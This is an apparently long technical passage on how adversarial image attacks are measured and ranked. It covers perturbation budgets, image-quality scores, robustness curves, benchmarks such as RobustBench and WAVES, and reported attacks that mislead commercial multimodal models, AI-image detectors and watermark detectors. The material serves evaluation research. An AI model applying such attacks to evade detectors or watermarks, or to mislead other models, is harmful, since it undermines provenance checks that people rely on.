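Eddoubi and colleagues released their attacked images as a benchmark, so readers can compare quality and success on the same images. They started with 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four generators, all cropped to 256 by 256 pixels. They used PGD to attack each image against seven detectors at once, at three budgets. The ASRs below are for four detectors not used in the attack.

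| | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SSIM | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mean LPIPS | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| ASR, detector built on DINOv2 | 10.2% | 14.7% | 21.9% |
| ASR, AIDE | 15.6% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| ASR, DDA | 44.2% | 63.1% | 82.6% |
| ASR, OmniAID | 63.4% | 81.4% | 88.1% |

The success rate rises and fidelity falls at every step, but low fidelity does not by itself produce a high success rate. The same images at 32/255, with a mean SSIM of 0.47, have an ASR of 21.9% against one detector and 88.1% against another. For a fifth detector, Effort, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered mean SSIM by 0.22 but raised the ASR only from 20.0% to 20.2%.

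The measured SSIM scores fall more slowly than the formula predicts for a single patch. A patch with σ of about 12.3 would match the measured 0.85 at 8/255, but it would score 0.59 at 16/255 and 0.26 at 32/255, where the measured score is 0.47. One likely reason is that a photograph mixes smooth and textured areas, and the strongly textured ones keep high scores as the budget grows. Another is that PGD may not have used all of the largest budget. It ran for ten steps of 0.03, so a value needed more than four steps in the same direction to get from zero to 0.125.

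Image quality also varies widely between images at the same budget, which an average score doesn't show. At 8/255, LPIPS had a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.07. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which attacks models that handle both images and text, describes the perturbation at ε = 8 as barely noticeable in some of its examples and more apparent in others.

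The same budget can give different quality scores in different studies. The attacks in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also reached the limit of 8/255, but had a mean SSIM of 0.892 and a mean LPIPS of 0.067, compared with the benchmark's 0.85 and 0.09. The difference could come from the pictures, the attack or the software that computed the scores. Cropping two pixels from the 2026 paper's images and resizing them gave an LPIPS of 0.074, and saving them as high-quality JPEG files gave 0.006.

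The budget can have a much larger effect on success when the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tried to make commercial multimodal models describe one picture as if it were another. Since they had no access to the models' internals, they computed the perturbations on three open versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. They then asked each commercial model to caption both the attacked picture and the target picture, and a separate language model rated how similar the two captions were. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success. These are the averages for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 100 pairs of pictures:

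| Budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The models would look almost immune to this attack if a paper reported results only at 4/255, and defenceless if it reported them only at 32/255. Yuan and colleagues describe 32/255 as far above the range that researchers conventionally treat as imperceptible.

Matching ε values do not justify pairing these ASRs with the benchmark's quality scores to conclude that a 60% success rate corresponds to an SSIM of 0.63. The two studies attacked different models with different methods on different images. One counts matching captions, while the other measures a relative drop in AUROC.

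Smaller experiments show the same general pattern, but the amount of quality lost for each gain in success differs. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), the larger of two budgets, 8/255, flipped five more of the 50 initially correct predictions, while median SSIM fell and median LPIPS rose. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that success also rose with ε in attacks on driving systems, but only marginally beyond the default budget, while visual quality kept falling noticeably. Such diminishing returns are expected, because once an attack has flipped the predictions for most images, few are left to flip, but a larger ε still damages every image.

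### Attacks that use only what they need

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that flips each image's label, so a larger budget does no further damage to images it could already flip. Moving every pixel value by 1 step might flip one image's label, while three other images might need 3, 6 and 10 steps.

- At a limit of 8, a fixed-budget attack that uses its full allowance flips three of the four images and leaves all of them with a PSNR of 30.1 dB. A perfect minimum-norm attack flips the same three with PSNRs of 48.1, 38.6 and 32.6 dB.
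- At a limit of 16, both attacks flip all four. The fixed-budget attack now leaves every image at 24.0 dB. The minimum-norm attack adds the fourth image at 28.1 dB and leaves the other three exactly as they were.

Under the minimum-norm attack, the average PSNR of the successful images still falls from 39.8 to 36.9 dB, but only because the average now includes a harder image. With such attacks, researchers can report how much change the images needed instead of how many changed class at one ε. For example, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) gives the median size of the successful ℓ2 perturbations.

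Minimum-norm attacks need to check whether the label has flipped. A transfer attacker who cannot query the target has to guess how large a perturbation is enough, and the attack fails if the guess is too low. This may help explain why *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* found almost no targeted successes at ε = 4 and many more at 16. It concludes that strong transfer between models seems to require larger perturbations.

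Even so, transfer attacks can often use less of the budget without losing success. Dai and colleagues kept ε at 16/255 and added a penalty that discourages perturbation values from reaching the limit. For MI-FGSM, a common transfer attack, PSNR rose from 26.92 to 29.48 dB and LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198, while ASR rose from 42.86% to 44.19%. The largest change in most attacked images was still the full 16 steps, and the researchers attribute the better image quality to fewer values reaching it. Two attacks with the same ε and the same largest change can therefore differ by more than 2 dB in PSNR.

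### More queries at the same budget

A larger query budget gives the attacker more chances to find a good perturbation, but does not raise the limit on the perturbation's size. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting success against the perturbation budget in one curve and against the number of steps or queries in another.

Yuan and colleagues varied both ε and the number of steps. With ε fixed at 16/255, their ASR rose from 29.0% after 50 steps to 48.7% after 100, 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. With ε at 8/255, the attack reached 28.3% after 300 steps, nearly the same as after 50 steps at 16/255. An attacker can therefore make up for a smaller perturbation with a longer search. If both attacks use their full ε, the images from the longer search have a PSNR 6 dB higher.

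Extra steps can still lower fidelity at first. An attack that starts from the clean image and takes small steps needs several to reach the limit, and the perturbation grows until it does. After that, more steps mostly change which pixel values go up and which go down.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case in which more queries barely reduce fidelity. The attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The attack partly converts a photograph back into noise and then regenerates it over five steps. Along the way, it repeatedly queries the target classifier and uses the returned probabilities to adjust the latent, the compressed form in which the generator represents the picture. The attack is unrestricted because it limits each adjustment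 to the latent but not the final change in pixels.

The researchers also tested a form of guidance that steers the generator towards the classifier's second-choice label. The table shows results for one version of the attack, averaged over eleven classifiers with a mean accuracy of 89.4% on the clean pictures. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Queries per step | Guidance | Accuracy under attack | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
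|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 21.3% | 23.25 dB | 0.108 | 59.4 |
| 120 | None | 12.1% | 23.28 dB | 0.107 | 59.6 |
| 60 | Moderate | 14.6% | 22.43 dB | 0.133 | 62.8 |
| 60 | Strong | 11.7% | 21.58 dB | 0.164 | 67.5 |

Doubling the queries without guidance cut accuracy by 9.2 percentage points and left the quality scores almost unchanged. Across all six versions of the attack that Chen and colleagues tested, with and without guidance, doubling the queries changed PSNR by at most 0.09 dB and LPIPS by at most 0.003. Strong guidance made the attack about as effective as doubling the queries, but it raised LPIPS by about half. The clean pictures already have an FID of 57.8 against the same reference set. The unguided attack with 60 queries adds 1.6 to this, and the strongly guided one adds 9.7.

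The limit on the latent helps explain the difference. With 60 queries per step, the attack can make two adjustments, just enough to reach the limit. Another 60 queries let it correct the direction of the change without making the change much larger. Guidance acts on the generator and is not subject to the limit, so it can add visible features of another class to the picture.

Much of the pixel error probably comes from regenerating the photograph rather than from attacking it. The weakest of the six attacks left the classifiers 79.6% accurate, yet its images had a PSNR of only 24.48 dB, about the same as an ℓ∞ attack that changes every pixel value by its full budget of 16/255.

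## Can one budget rank models or attacks?

A ranking of models or attacks at one budget holds only for that budget, because the order can change with ε. A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε, shows where the order changes.

### From distances to a curve

A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve in one run. For each test image, it returns a distance d, the size of the smallest change it found that causes an error. Images that the model already gets wrong have d = 0. Robust accuracy at any budget is then:

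ρ(ε) = (images with d > ε) ÷ (all test images)

Suppose four images have distances of 1, 3, 6 and 10 steps of 1/255 to their nearest adversarial examples. The model still classifies three of them correctly at ε = 2, two at ε = 5, one at ε = 8 and none at ε = 10. The area under the curve of accuracy against ε is 5, which is also the average of the four distances. The area always equals the average distance if the curve continues until accuracy reaches zero.

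Attacks such as PGD work at a fixed budget, so they have to run again for every point on the curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses a binary search to find the smallest budget at which such an attack succeeds on each image. As with a single robust accuracy, the measured curve is only an upper bound on the true one.

### When curves cross

Take two invented models, with ε in steps of 1/255:

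| ε | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 80% | 72% | 58% | 42% | 25% |

Model A leads by three points at ε = 4, but model B leads by three at ε = 8. A paper that tests only one of these budgets will correctly report which model is more robust at that budget, but readers may wrongly conclude that the same model is more robust in general.

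Another way to compare models is by the area under the whole curve. The trapezoid rule averages the accuracies at the two ends of each interval and multiplies by the width. A's first interval gives (90 + 75) ÷ 2 × 4 = 330, and its four intervals add up to 840. B's total is 898, so B ranks higher over this range. But if the range stops at 8, A ranks higher by 590 to 564, and if it stops at 12, B leads by only 764 to 760. Using the area means choosing a range instead of a single budget, and it weights every budget in that range equally.

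The ranking of two models can also depend on whether they are compared by robust accuracy or ASR. At ε = 4, an attack flips 15 of A's 90 correct answers (16.7%) and 8 of B's 80 (10%), so B does better on ASR. A has the higher robust accuracy, with 75 correct answers left to B's 72, but only because it started with more.

Real models cross as well. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks in four ways. These are their robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attacks:

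| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255, both ordinary budgets for CIFAR-10. Testing a few more budgets would not guarantee a stable ranking. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier wins at every budget in the first set and the other wins at every budget in the second. Of 22 robustness papers they checked from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget.

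Some models swap rank only at budgets too large to matter much. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* compares the hardened network from Mądry and colleagues with another, TRADES. TRADES is more accurate at ε = 0.05, about 13 steps of 1/255, and less accurate at 0.15, about 38 steps. An attack that changes every pixel by all 38 steps leaves a PSNR of only 16.5 dB, so the second result matters little for attackers who need the picture to look normal.

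### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, ranks models at one fixed budget for each combination of dataset and norm. It tests them with AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, tries to raise the usual loss.
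2. APGD runs again with a different loss, based on the gap between the model's score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one. Dividing this gap by the difference between the model's highest and third-highest scores keeps the loss the same if a defence simply multiplies all its scores by a constant.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, looks for the nearest error.
4. Square Attack searches at random, without gradients.

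An image counts as correct only if the model gets it right under all four attacks. The attacks often fail on different images, so together they find more errors than any one alone. Their settings stay the same for every model, so researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each model beside the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Readers can therefore see whether another attack has since lowered the model's accuracy further.

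### Ranking models without choosing a budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) measured how much such rankings depend on ε. They tested 30 models trained to resist attacks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, with 1,000 images from each dataset. They used four norms: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 (the sum of the sizes of the changes) and ℓ0 (the number of values changed). AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version, so they ran it under the other three norms and ranked the models at ten budgets.

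Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Ranks can exaggerate small differences. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. Other changes in rank involved much larger differences, as when model C19 led C9 by 71.1% to 58.9% at that budget but C9 overtook it at larger ones.

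Much of the reshuffling under ℓ∞ probably happens at budgets below the reference, where clean accuracy still strongly affects the order. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models under ℓ∞ whose order reversed above the reference budget, the ImageNet models I1 and I3, and one reversal cannot move ten models by two places each. The rank shifts, however, come from the full grid of budgets, so they also include changes below the reference.

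Even so, there were probably other crossings above the reference. I3 has the highest accuracy of the ten ImageNet models at 4/255 but only the fourth-largest area under its curve, so the three models with larger areas must beat it at some other budgets. Each of those three still classifies more than half the images correctly at 4/255, so much of their area lies at larger budgets.

To rank models without choosing a budget, the researchers need good estimates of the distances, so they start with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks. Most can run from several random starting points, and all can target particular wrong labels. For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances give a curve called the attack frontier, which shows the lowest robust accuracy measured with the pool at each budget. Running every attack in full would take a lot of computation, so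 they select combinations that come close to the frontier within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

They then compute a Defense Optimality Index (DOI) for each model:

1. Use the selected attacks to find a distance for every image on every model.
2. Compute the area under each model's curve, which equals its average distance.
3. For each image, take the largest distance that any model achieved. These distances give the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that matches the best real model on every image.
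4. Divide each model's area by the area under the defence frontier.

Suppose model P has distances of 2 and 10 on two images, and model Q has 6 and 4. Their averages are 6 and 5. The defence frontier has distances of 6 and 10, which average 8, so P's DOI is 75% and Q's is 62.5%.

If model R joins the comparison with distances of 12 and 1, the frontier's average rises to 11. P's DOI falls to 54.5% and Q's to 45.5%, although neither model has changed. P still ranks above Q because both scores have the same denominator. But a new attack that reduces P's distance on the second image from 10 to 7 would lower P's average to 4.5 and put Q ahead. A DOI therefore depends on both the models and the attacks in the comparison.

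The index also gives a lot of weight to images that are very hard to attack. P originally beats Q because of the image with a distance of 10, but an attacker limited to ε = 3 could fool P on one of the two images and Q on neither. In a real example, C9's DOI under ℓ2 is slightly higher than C19's (60.4% against 59.5%), although C9 is 12 points less accurate at the standard budget.

A DOI also applies to only one norm. C6, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest DOI under ℓ∞, ranks 16th of 20 under ℓ2. Its developers had trained it against ℓ∞ attacks.

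### Strong model or weak attack?

Weak attacks make models look more robust than they are, and even a strong attack can miss errors under some norms. At an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, AutoAttack reduced I3's accuracy to 20.3%, but the 12,000-query combination from Scionis and colleagues reduced it to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the norm researchers use most, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, reducing robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more than the combination did on the 13 held-out models.

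Some defences make attacks fail without making the model robust. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values before classification, so PGD can no longer use it to find adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, and an attack that does not rely on that gradient may find them. The seven attacks in the *Adversarial Frontiers* pool all use gradients, so testing with them may overstate how robust such defences are. AutoAttack is less exposed to this problem because it includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

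Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks for weak attacks:

- The success rate should reach 100% at a large enough budget. With no limit, an attacker could simply replace the picture with one of something else.
- Doubling the number of iterations should not raise the success rate. At 8/255, attacks with full access to the model usually settle within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but researchers have found a case that needed a million.
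- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not. If random search fools the model on images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading.
- An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step.

The first check needs a curve that extends well beyond the usual budgets. Suppose model B's accuracy stayed at 25% from ε = 16 to ε = 255. The flat line would show that the attack was broken, but a single test at ε = 16 would look normal. Passing every check doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy their whole checklist.

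Even AutoAttack doesn't always pass the iteration check. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) let two of AutoAttack's attacks run past their default limits on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a 100-class version of ImageNet. The attacks often found their best solutions only after those limits. For APGD, a better solution means a higher loss, which doesn't always cause another misclassification, so the extra iterations may affect robust accuracy less than they affect the search.

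### Ranking attacks

Two attacks can look equally good at one budget even when one needs changes about twice as large as the other. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* tests NES, SPSA and 𝒩ATTACK, three attacks that query the model without seeing its internals. All three reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy at 8/255, but the median distance they needed was 0.004 for NES, 0.003 for SPSA and 0.002 for 𝒩ATTACK.

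Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compare attacks over the whole curve instead. Their optimality score, which the first section mentioned, uses the same attack frontier as the DOI study. The formula is:

optimality = (M − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (M − area under the frontier)

M is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. It is the area an attack would have if it never succeeded within that range. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the frontier reaches zero at ε = 20, so M is 1,800. If the frontier has an area of 800 and an attack has an area of 900, the attack's optimality is (1,800 − 900) ÷ (1,800 − 800), or 90%. Including M lets the researchers average scores across models with different clean accuracies, which they could not fairly do with the raw areas.

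They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, with at most 2,000 queries per image. Several implementations failed the 100% check. Even with no limit on the perturbation, one library's version of the BB attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm. They also found coding errors that made some attacks crash, in one case because a single image in a batch had an unexpected label number.

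Other differences came from default settings. The APGD implementation that scored 26% under ℓ1 restarted from five random points, while the versions that did well used one. The extra restarts used up the 2,000-query limit before the search could reach smaller budgets, so the low score partly reflects that limit. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD's original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97.0%. The two versions used different losses by default. Reporting only "we used APGD" therefore omits implementation details that can matter more than the choice of attack.

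The best attack also varies with the setting. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks, 568 of them new, by recombining parts of known ones. They compared each attack with the lowest model accuracy that any of the attacks achieved for a given budget. An attack's relative performance depended heavily on the dataset, the norm and whether the model had been trained to resist attacks.

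### The case for a fixed budget

One important advantage of a fixed budget is that it makes claims precise enough to disprove. If researchers state that a model is at least 60% accurate under any ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, one stronger attack within that limit can prove them wrong. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a precise threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, so that others can test it. They also say that anyone trying to break a defence should stay within its stated limits. Success at 16/255 would be useful to know about but would not refute a claim about 8/255.

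Computation is another reason. AutoAttack can stop testing an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so robust models take longest to test. In the ℓ∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, its query count ranged from 192 on one of the 13 test models to 6,691 on another. Repeating that at ten budgets would take a lot of computation. Minimum-norm attacks reduce the extra computation, and researchers can sometimes stop early. With 4,000 queries per image, C9's ℓ∞ curve already lay entirely below C6's curve after 12,000. More queries could only have lowered C9's curve, so it would have stayed below that one.

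A fixed budget also makes results comparable across years. Croce and colleagues evaluated more than 120 models under the same rules, and anyone can add another without changing the existing scores. A DOI, however, changes whenever a new model extends the defence frontier, so Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed reference pool that lets researchers score new models against the same frontier.

The usual budgets are somewhat arbitrary. RobustBench justifies its budgets on the grounds that the correct label should stay the same, but Liang and colleagues point out that this reasoning would support other values too. A fixed budget also encourages developers to optimise for it. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models, trained on simple images of digits and clothing, changed slope near the budget used in training. They suggest that the models may have overfitted to that budget,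 with many images staying safe just up to the limit and failing soon after.

A leaderboard can reasonably keep one budget if it also publishes the curves. If two curves never cross, any budget gives the right order, although the gap may vary. If they do cross, the choice between the models depends on how large a change an attacker could realistically make.

### A norm is not a measure of visible damage

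The horizontal axis of a robustness curve shows the size of the change, not how visible it is. In the SSIM calculations, the same ε lowered the score more in smooth areas than in textured ones. If attacks on model A mostly change grass and attacks on model B mostly change sky, comparing the two models at ε = 8 means comparing pictures with very different amounts of visible damage.

A minimum-norm attack does not solve this, because it minimises only the chosen norm and may produce a conspicuous change when a less visible one would be slightly larger in that norm. Researchers can put an image-quality score on the horizontal axis instead, but they need to check separately whether the attacked images still match their labels, even at the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

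## How can attacks be compared at equal image quality?

Researchers can plot success rate against a quality score, combine several quality scores into one number, or limit the attack with a perceptual score instead of a norm. All three are fairer than comparing attacks at the same ε, but the ranking can still depend on choices that have little to do with the attacks.

### Plotting success against quality

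To draw a success-against-quality curve, researchers run an attack at several strengths and plot one point for each, with the success rate on one axis and the average SSIM or LPIPS on the other. They can then compare two attacks at the same quality or at the same success rate. If no tested strength gives the chosen value, they interpolate linearly between the two nearest points.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, used such curves because they considered it unfair to compare attacks at the same ε when some change more pixels than others. Their method, PDR, adds SSIM to the objective of an existing attack:

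maximise L + λ × (SSIM − T)

L is the attack's original objective, T is a target for SSIM, and λ is a weight that the attack adjusts separately for each image. The attack raises λ when SSIM is below T, to give more weight to image quality, and lowers it when SSIM is above T, to give more weight to fooling the model.

They added PDR to several transfer attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They moved the ordinary attacks along the curve by changing ε, and the attacks with PDR by changing T. At a 90% success rate against MobileNet-v2, a small image classifier, the attacks with PDR kept SSIM above 0.90, while the ordinary attacks fell below 0.75.

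The advantage is much smaller for some attacks if LPIPS replaces SSIM. These are the results for MI-FGSM, one of the ordinary attacks, against the same classifier:

| Attack | Setting | ASR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ε = 4/255 | 60.4% | 0.958 | 0.151 |
| MI-FGSM | ε = 8/255 | 80.6% | 0.872 | 0.255 |
| MI-FGSM | ε = 16/255 | 92.7% | 0.686 | 0.376 |
| MI-FGSM with PDR | T = 0.98 | 80.2% | 0.974 | 0.228 |
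| MI-FGSM with PDR | T = 0.96 | 85.4% | 0.958 | 0.276 |
| MI-FGSM with PDR | T = 0.92 | 91.5% | 0.918 | 0.333 |

At an SSIM of 0.958, PDR raises the success rate from 60.4% to 85.4%, a gain of 25 points. But the PDR images at that setting have an LPIPS of 0.276. Interpolating linearly between the ordinary attack's results at 8/255 and 16/255 gives a success rate of about 82.7% at the same LPIPS, which reduces PDR's gain to less than 3 points. PDR optimises SSIM directly, so comparing attacks at equal SSIM favours it. More of the gain remains for DIM, a transfer attack that randomly resizes the image as it runs. With T at 0.92, its gain falls from about 33 points at equal SSIM to 14 at equal LPIPS.

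*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, August 2026) reports a similar disagreement between the two scores. The study covers attacks on detectors that rely on an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures. An autoencoder usually rebuilds its own generator's pictures more accurately than real photographs, so these detectors treat a small error as a sign that a picture is AI-generated. The researchers tried two ways to increase the error. The latent attack changes the compressed version of the picture, and the pixel attack increases the LPIPS distance between the picture and its rebuilt copy.

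They plotted the detectors' AUROC against LPIPS and SSIM for pictures from the generator Midjourney. At ε = 3/255, both attacks pushed AUROC below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Both had a mean SSIM of about 0.96, but LPIPS was about 0.24 for the latent attack and 0.38 for the pixel attack. Part of that gap may come from the pixel attack's objective, which manipulates the features that LPIPS compares.

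Demchenko and colleagues also plotted ordinary damage such as blur, noise and JPEG compression. At a given LPIPS, the attacks generally lowered AUROC more than this damage did. JPEG compression scored well on LPIPS despite leaving significant artefacts, so equal LPIPS did not guarantee equal visible damage. The sample included only 300 generated pictures, from three generators, and 100 real ones. With about 100 pictures of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so small gaps between the curves could be due to chance.

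Averaging image quality can also hide differences between attacks. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half the images. The first lowers SSIM to 0.90 on every image. The second lowers it to 0.80 when it succeeds and returns the original image when it fails. Both have an average SSIM of 0.90 and a success rate of 50%, so they share a point on the graph, even though the images that fool the model look worse under the second attack. Researchers can avoid this by counting a success only if the altered image also meets a minimum quality. With a minimum SSIM of 0.85, the first attack would still score 50%, but the second would score 0%.

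Unlike a combined score, these curves don't change when another attack is added, and nobody has to decide how much each quality measure should count. But the researcher still has to choose the measure for the axis, and both SSIM and LPIPS can unfairly penalize attacks that rotate or crop the picture.

### Combining eight measures

*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combines eight quality measures to compare attacks on invisible watermarks, which are hidden signals that show that a picture came from a particular image generator. An attack succeeds if the detector no longer finds the signal. The benchmark covers 26 attacks, three watermarks and three datasets of 5,000 images each.

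The researchers measured detection by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags one in 1,000 pictures without a watermark, then calculated the share of watermarked pictures it still catches, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

They calculated the quality loss as follows:

1. Score the attacked images on all eight measures, and treat higher values as worse for every measure.
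2. For each measure, collect the scores from all attacks, watermarks and datasets. Find v₁₀, the value that 10% of the scores fall below, and v₉₀, the value that 90% fall below.
3. Rescale the measure so that v₁₀ becomes 0.1 and v₉₀ becomes 0.9. On a linear scale, a score of v becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × (v − v₁₀) ÷ (v₉₀ − v₁₀).
4. Average the measures within each of four groups, then average the four groups.

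The first group contains PSNR, SSIM and normalised mutual information, which measures how well the pixel values of one image predict those of the other. The second contains FID and a variant that uses features from CLIP instead of Inception-v3. LPIPS is a group by itself, and the last group measures changes in two automatic ratings, one for how attractive a picture is and one for visible artefacts.

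Suppose v₁₀ is 0.05 and v₉₀ is 0.45 for LPIPS. An LPIPS of 0.25 lies halfway between them, so it becomes 0.5. An LPIPS of 0.60 becomes 1.2, because the scale does not stop at 1.

The final step is to plot detection against quality loss and read off the loss at which detection falls to 95% and to 70%. These are some of the results for a watermark called Tree-Ring:

| Attack | Average detection | Average quality loss | Quality loss at 70% detection |
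|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 56.3% | 1.221 | 1.112 |
| Rotation | 37.5% | 0.648 | 0.521 |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2% | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| One adversarial attack | 49.9% | 0.145 | 0.102 |

Average detection rates were fairly similar under blur and the adversarial attack, but blur damaged the images far more. Cropping was the strongest of these four attacks by detection rate alone. When image quality is also counted, *WAVES* ranks the adversarial attack joint first of 26, cropping 18th and blur 20th.

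The averages depend on which strengths the researchers tested. A gentler range of blurs would have had a lower average quality loss and a higher average detection rate, with no change to the method. Comparing quality loss at a fixed detection rate largely avoids this problem, but only if the attack's curve crosses that rate. For Tree-Ring, 13 of the 26 attacks never crossed the 95% line. *WAVES* gives a score of minus infinity to the seven that were below it at every strength tested and plus infinity to the six that were always above it. It then separates attacks with the same score by using the 70% line, followed by the averages.

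### What can change a combined ranking

Adding attacks to the pool can change the ranking, because the new attacks affect v₁₀ and v₉₀. A simpler benchmark might average only LPIPS and FID, with v₁₀ = 0.05 and v₉₀ = 0.45 for LPIPS, and v₁₀ = 10 and v₉₀ = 50 for FID.

- Attack X has an LPIPS of 0.25 and an FID of 20. These become 0.5 and 0.3, for an average quality loss of 0.40.
- Attack Y has an LPIPS of 0.15 and an FID of 35. These become 0.3 and 0.6, for an average of 0.45.

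X has the lower loss. Suppose the researchers then add several attacks with very high FIDs, which raise v₉₀ for FID to 130. The rescaled FIDs fall to 0.17 for X and 0.27 for Y, so the averages become 0.33 and 0.28. Y now has the lower loss, although neither attack's images have changed.

The weights can also reverse a ranking. Because *WAVES* averages by group, LPIPS counts for a quarter of the result and SSIM for only a twelfth. Suppose attack A has a rescaled loss of 0.9 on LPIPS and 0.3 on everything else, while attack B has 0.9 on PSNR, SSIM and mutual information and 0.2 on everything else. With the group weights, A loses 0.45 and B loses 0.375, so B looks better. If all eight measures counted equally, A would lose 0.375 and B 0.46, so A would look better.

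An and colleagues justify combining the eight measures by showing that all of them gave similar rankings on Tree-Ring images from one dataset. The exact weights therefore matter less for those attacks. They may still matter for others, such as the two attacks on Midjourney pictures that had equal SSIM but very different LPIPS.

Rotation and cropping are also hard to compare with other attacks, because four of the eight measures (PSNR, SSIM, mutual information and LPIPS) count moved content as damage. The penalty is partly justified, since the tested rotations ranged from 9 to 45 degrees and a crop removes part of the scene. But someone who wants to reuse a picture may not mind a slight tilt. Researchers could rotate the attacked picture back before scoring it, or rank rotation and cropping attacks separately.

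The combined score also leaves out how much the attacker has to know. One of the two attacks that tied for first on Tree-Ring needs images from the same generator both with and without the watermark. *WAVES* calls this unrealistic for commercial generators that watermark everything, and excludes that attack when it compares the watermarks.

### Multiplying success and quality

A 2021 contest combined success and quality in a single score. Teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers they could not inspect, with no limit on the pixel changes. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, give the formula for the first two rounds:

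score = 100 × ASR × √(1 − FID ÷ 200) × √(1 − 2 × (LPIPS − 0.2))

The formula treats any FID above 200 as 200, any LPIPS below 0.2 as 0.2 and any LPIPS above 0.7 as 0.7. The organisers included LPIPS to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which could fool the classifiers and still have a low FID.

Multiplying the terms hides which one changed. These four invented attacks all score about 60:

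| Attack | ASR | FID | LPIPS | FID term | LPIPS term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 20 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 60 |
| B | 80% | 87.5 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 60 |
| C | 80% | 20 | 0.388 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 60 |
| D | 100% | 72 | 0.419 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 60 |

The tie also depends on the square roots, which reduce the penalty for damage. Without them, A would score 57, B and C 45, and D 36. Because of the lower limit on LPIPS, a team gains nothing by reducing LPIPS from 0.2 to 0.1. Unlike the scaling in *WAVES*, these constants are fixed, so a new entry cannot change anyone else's score.

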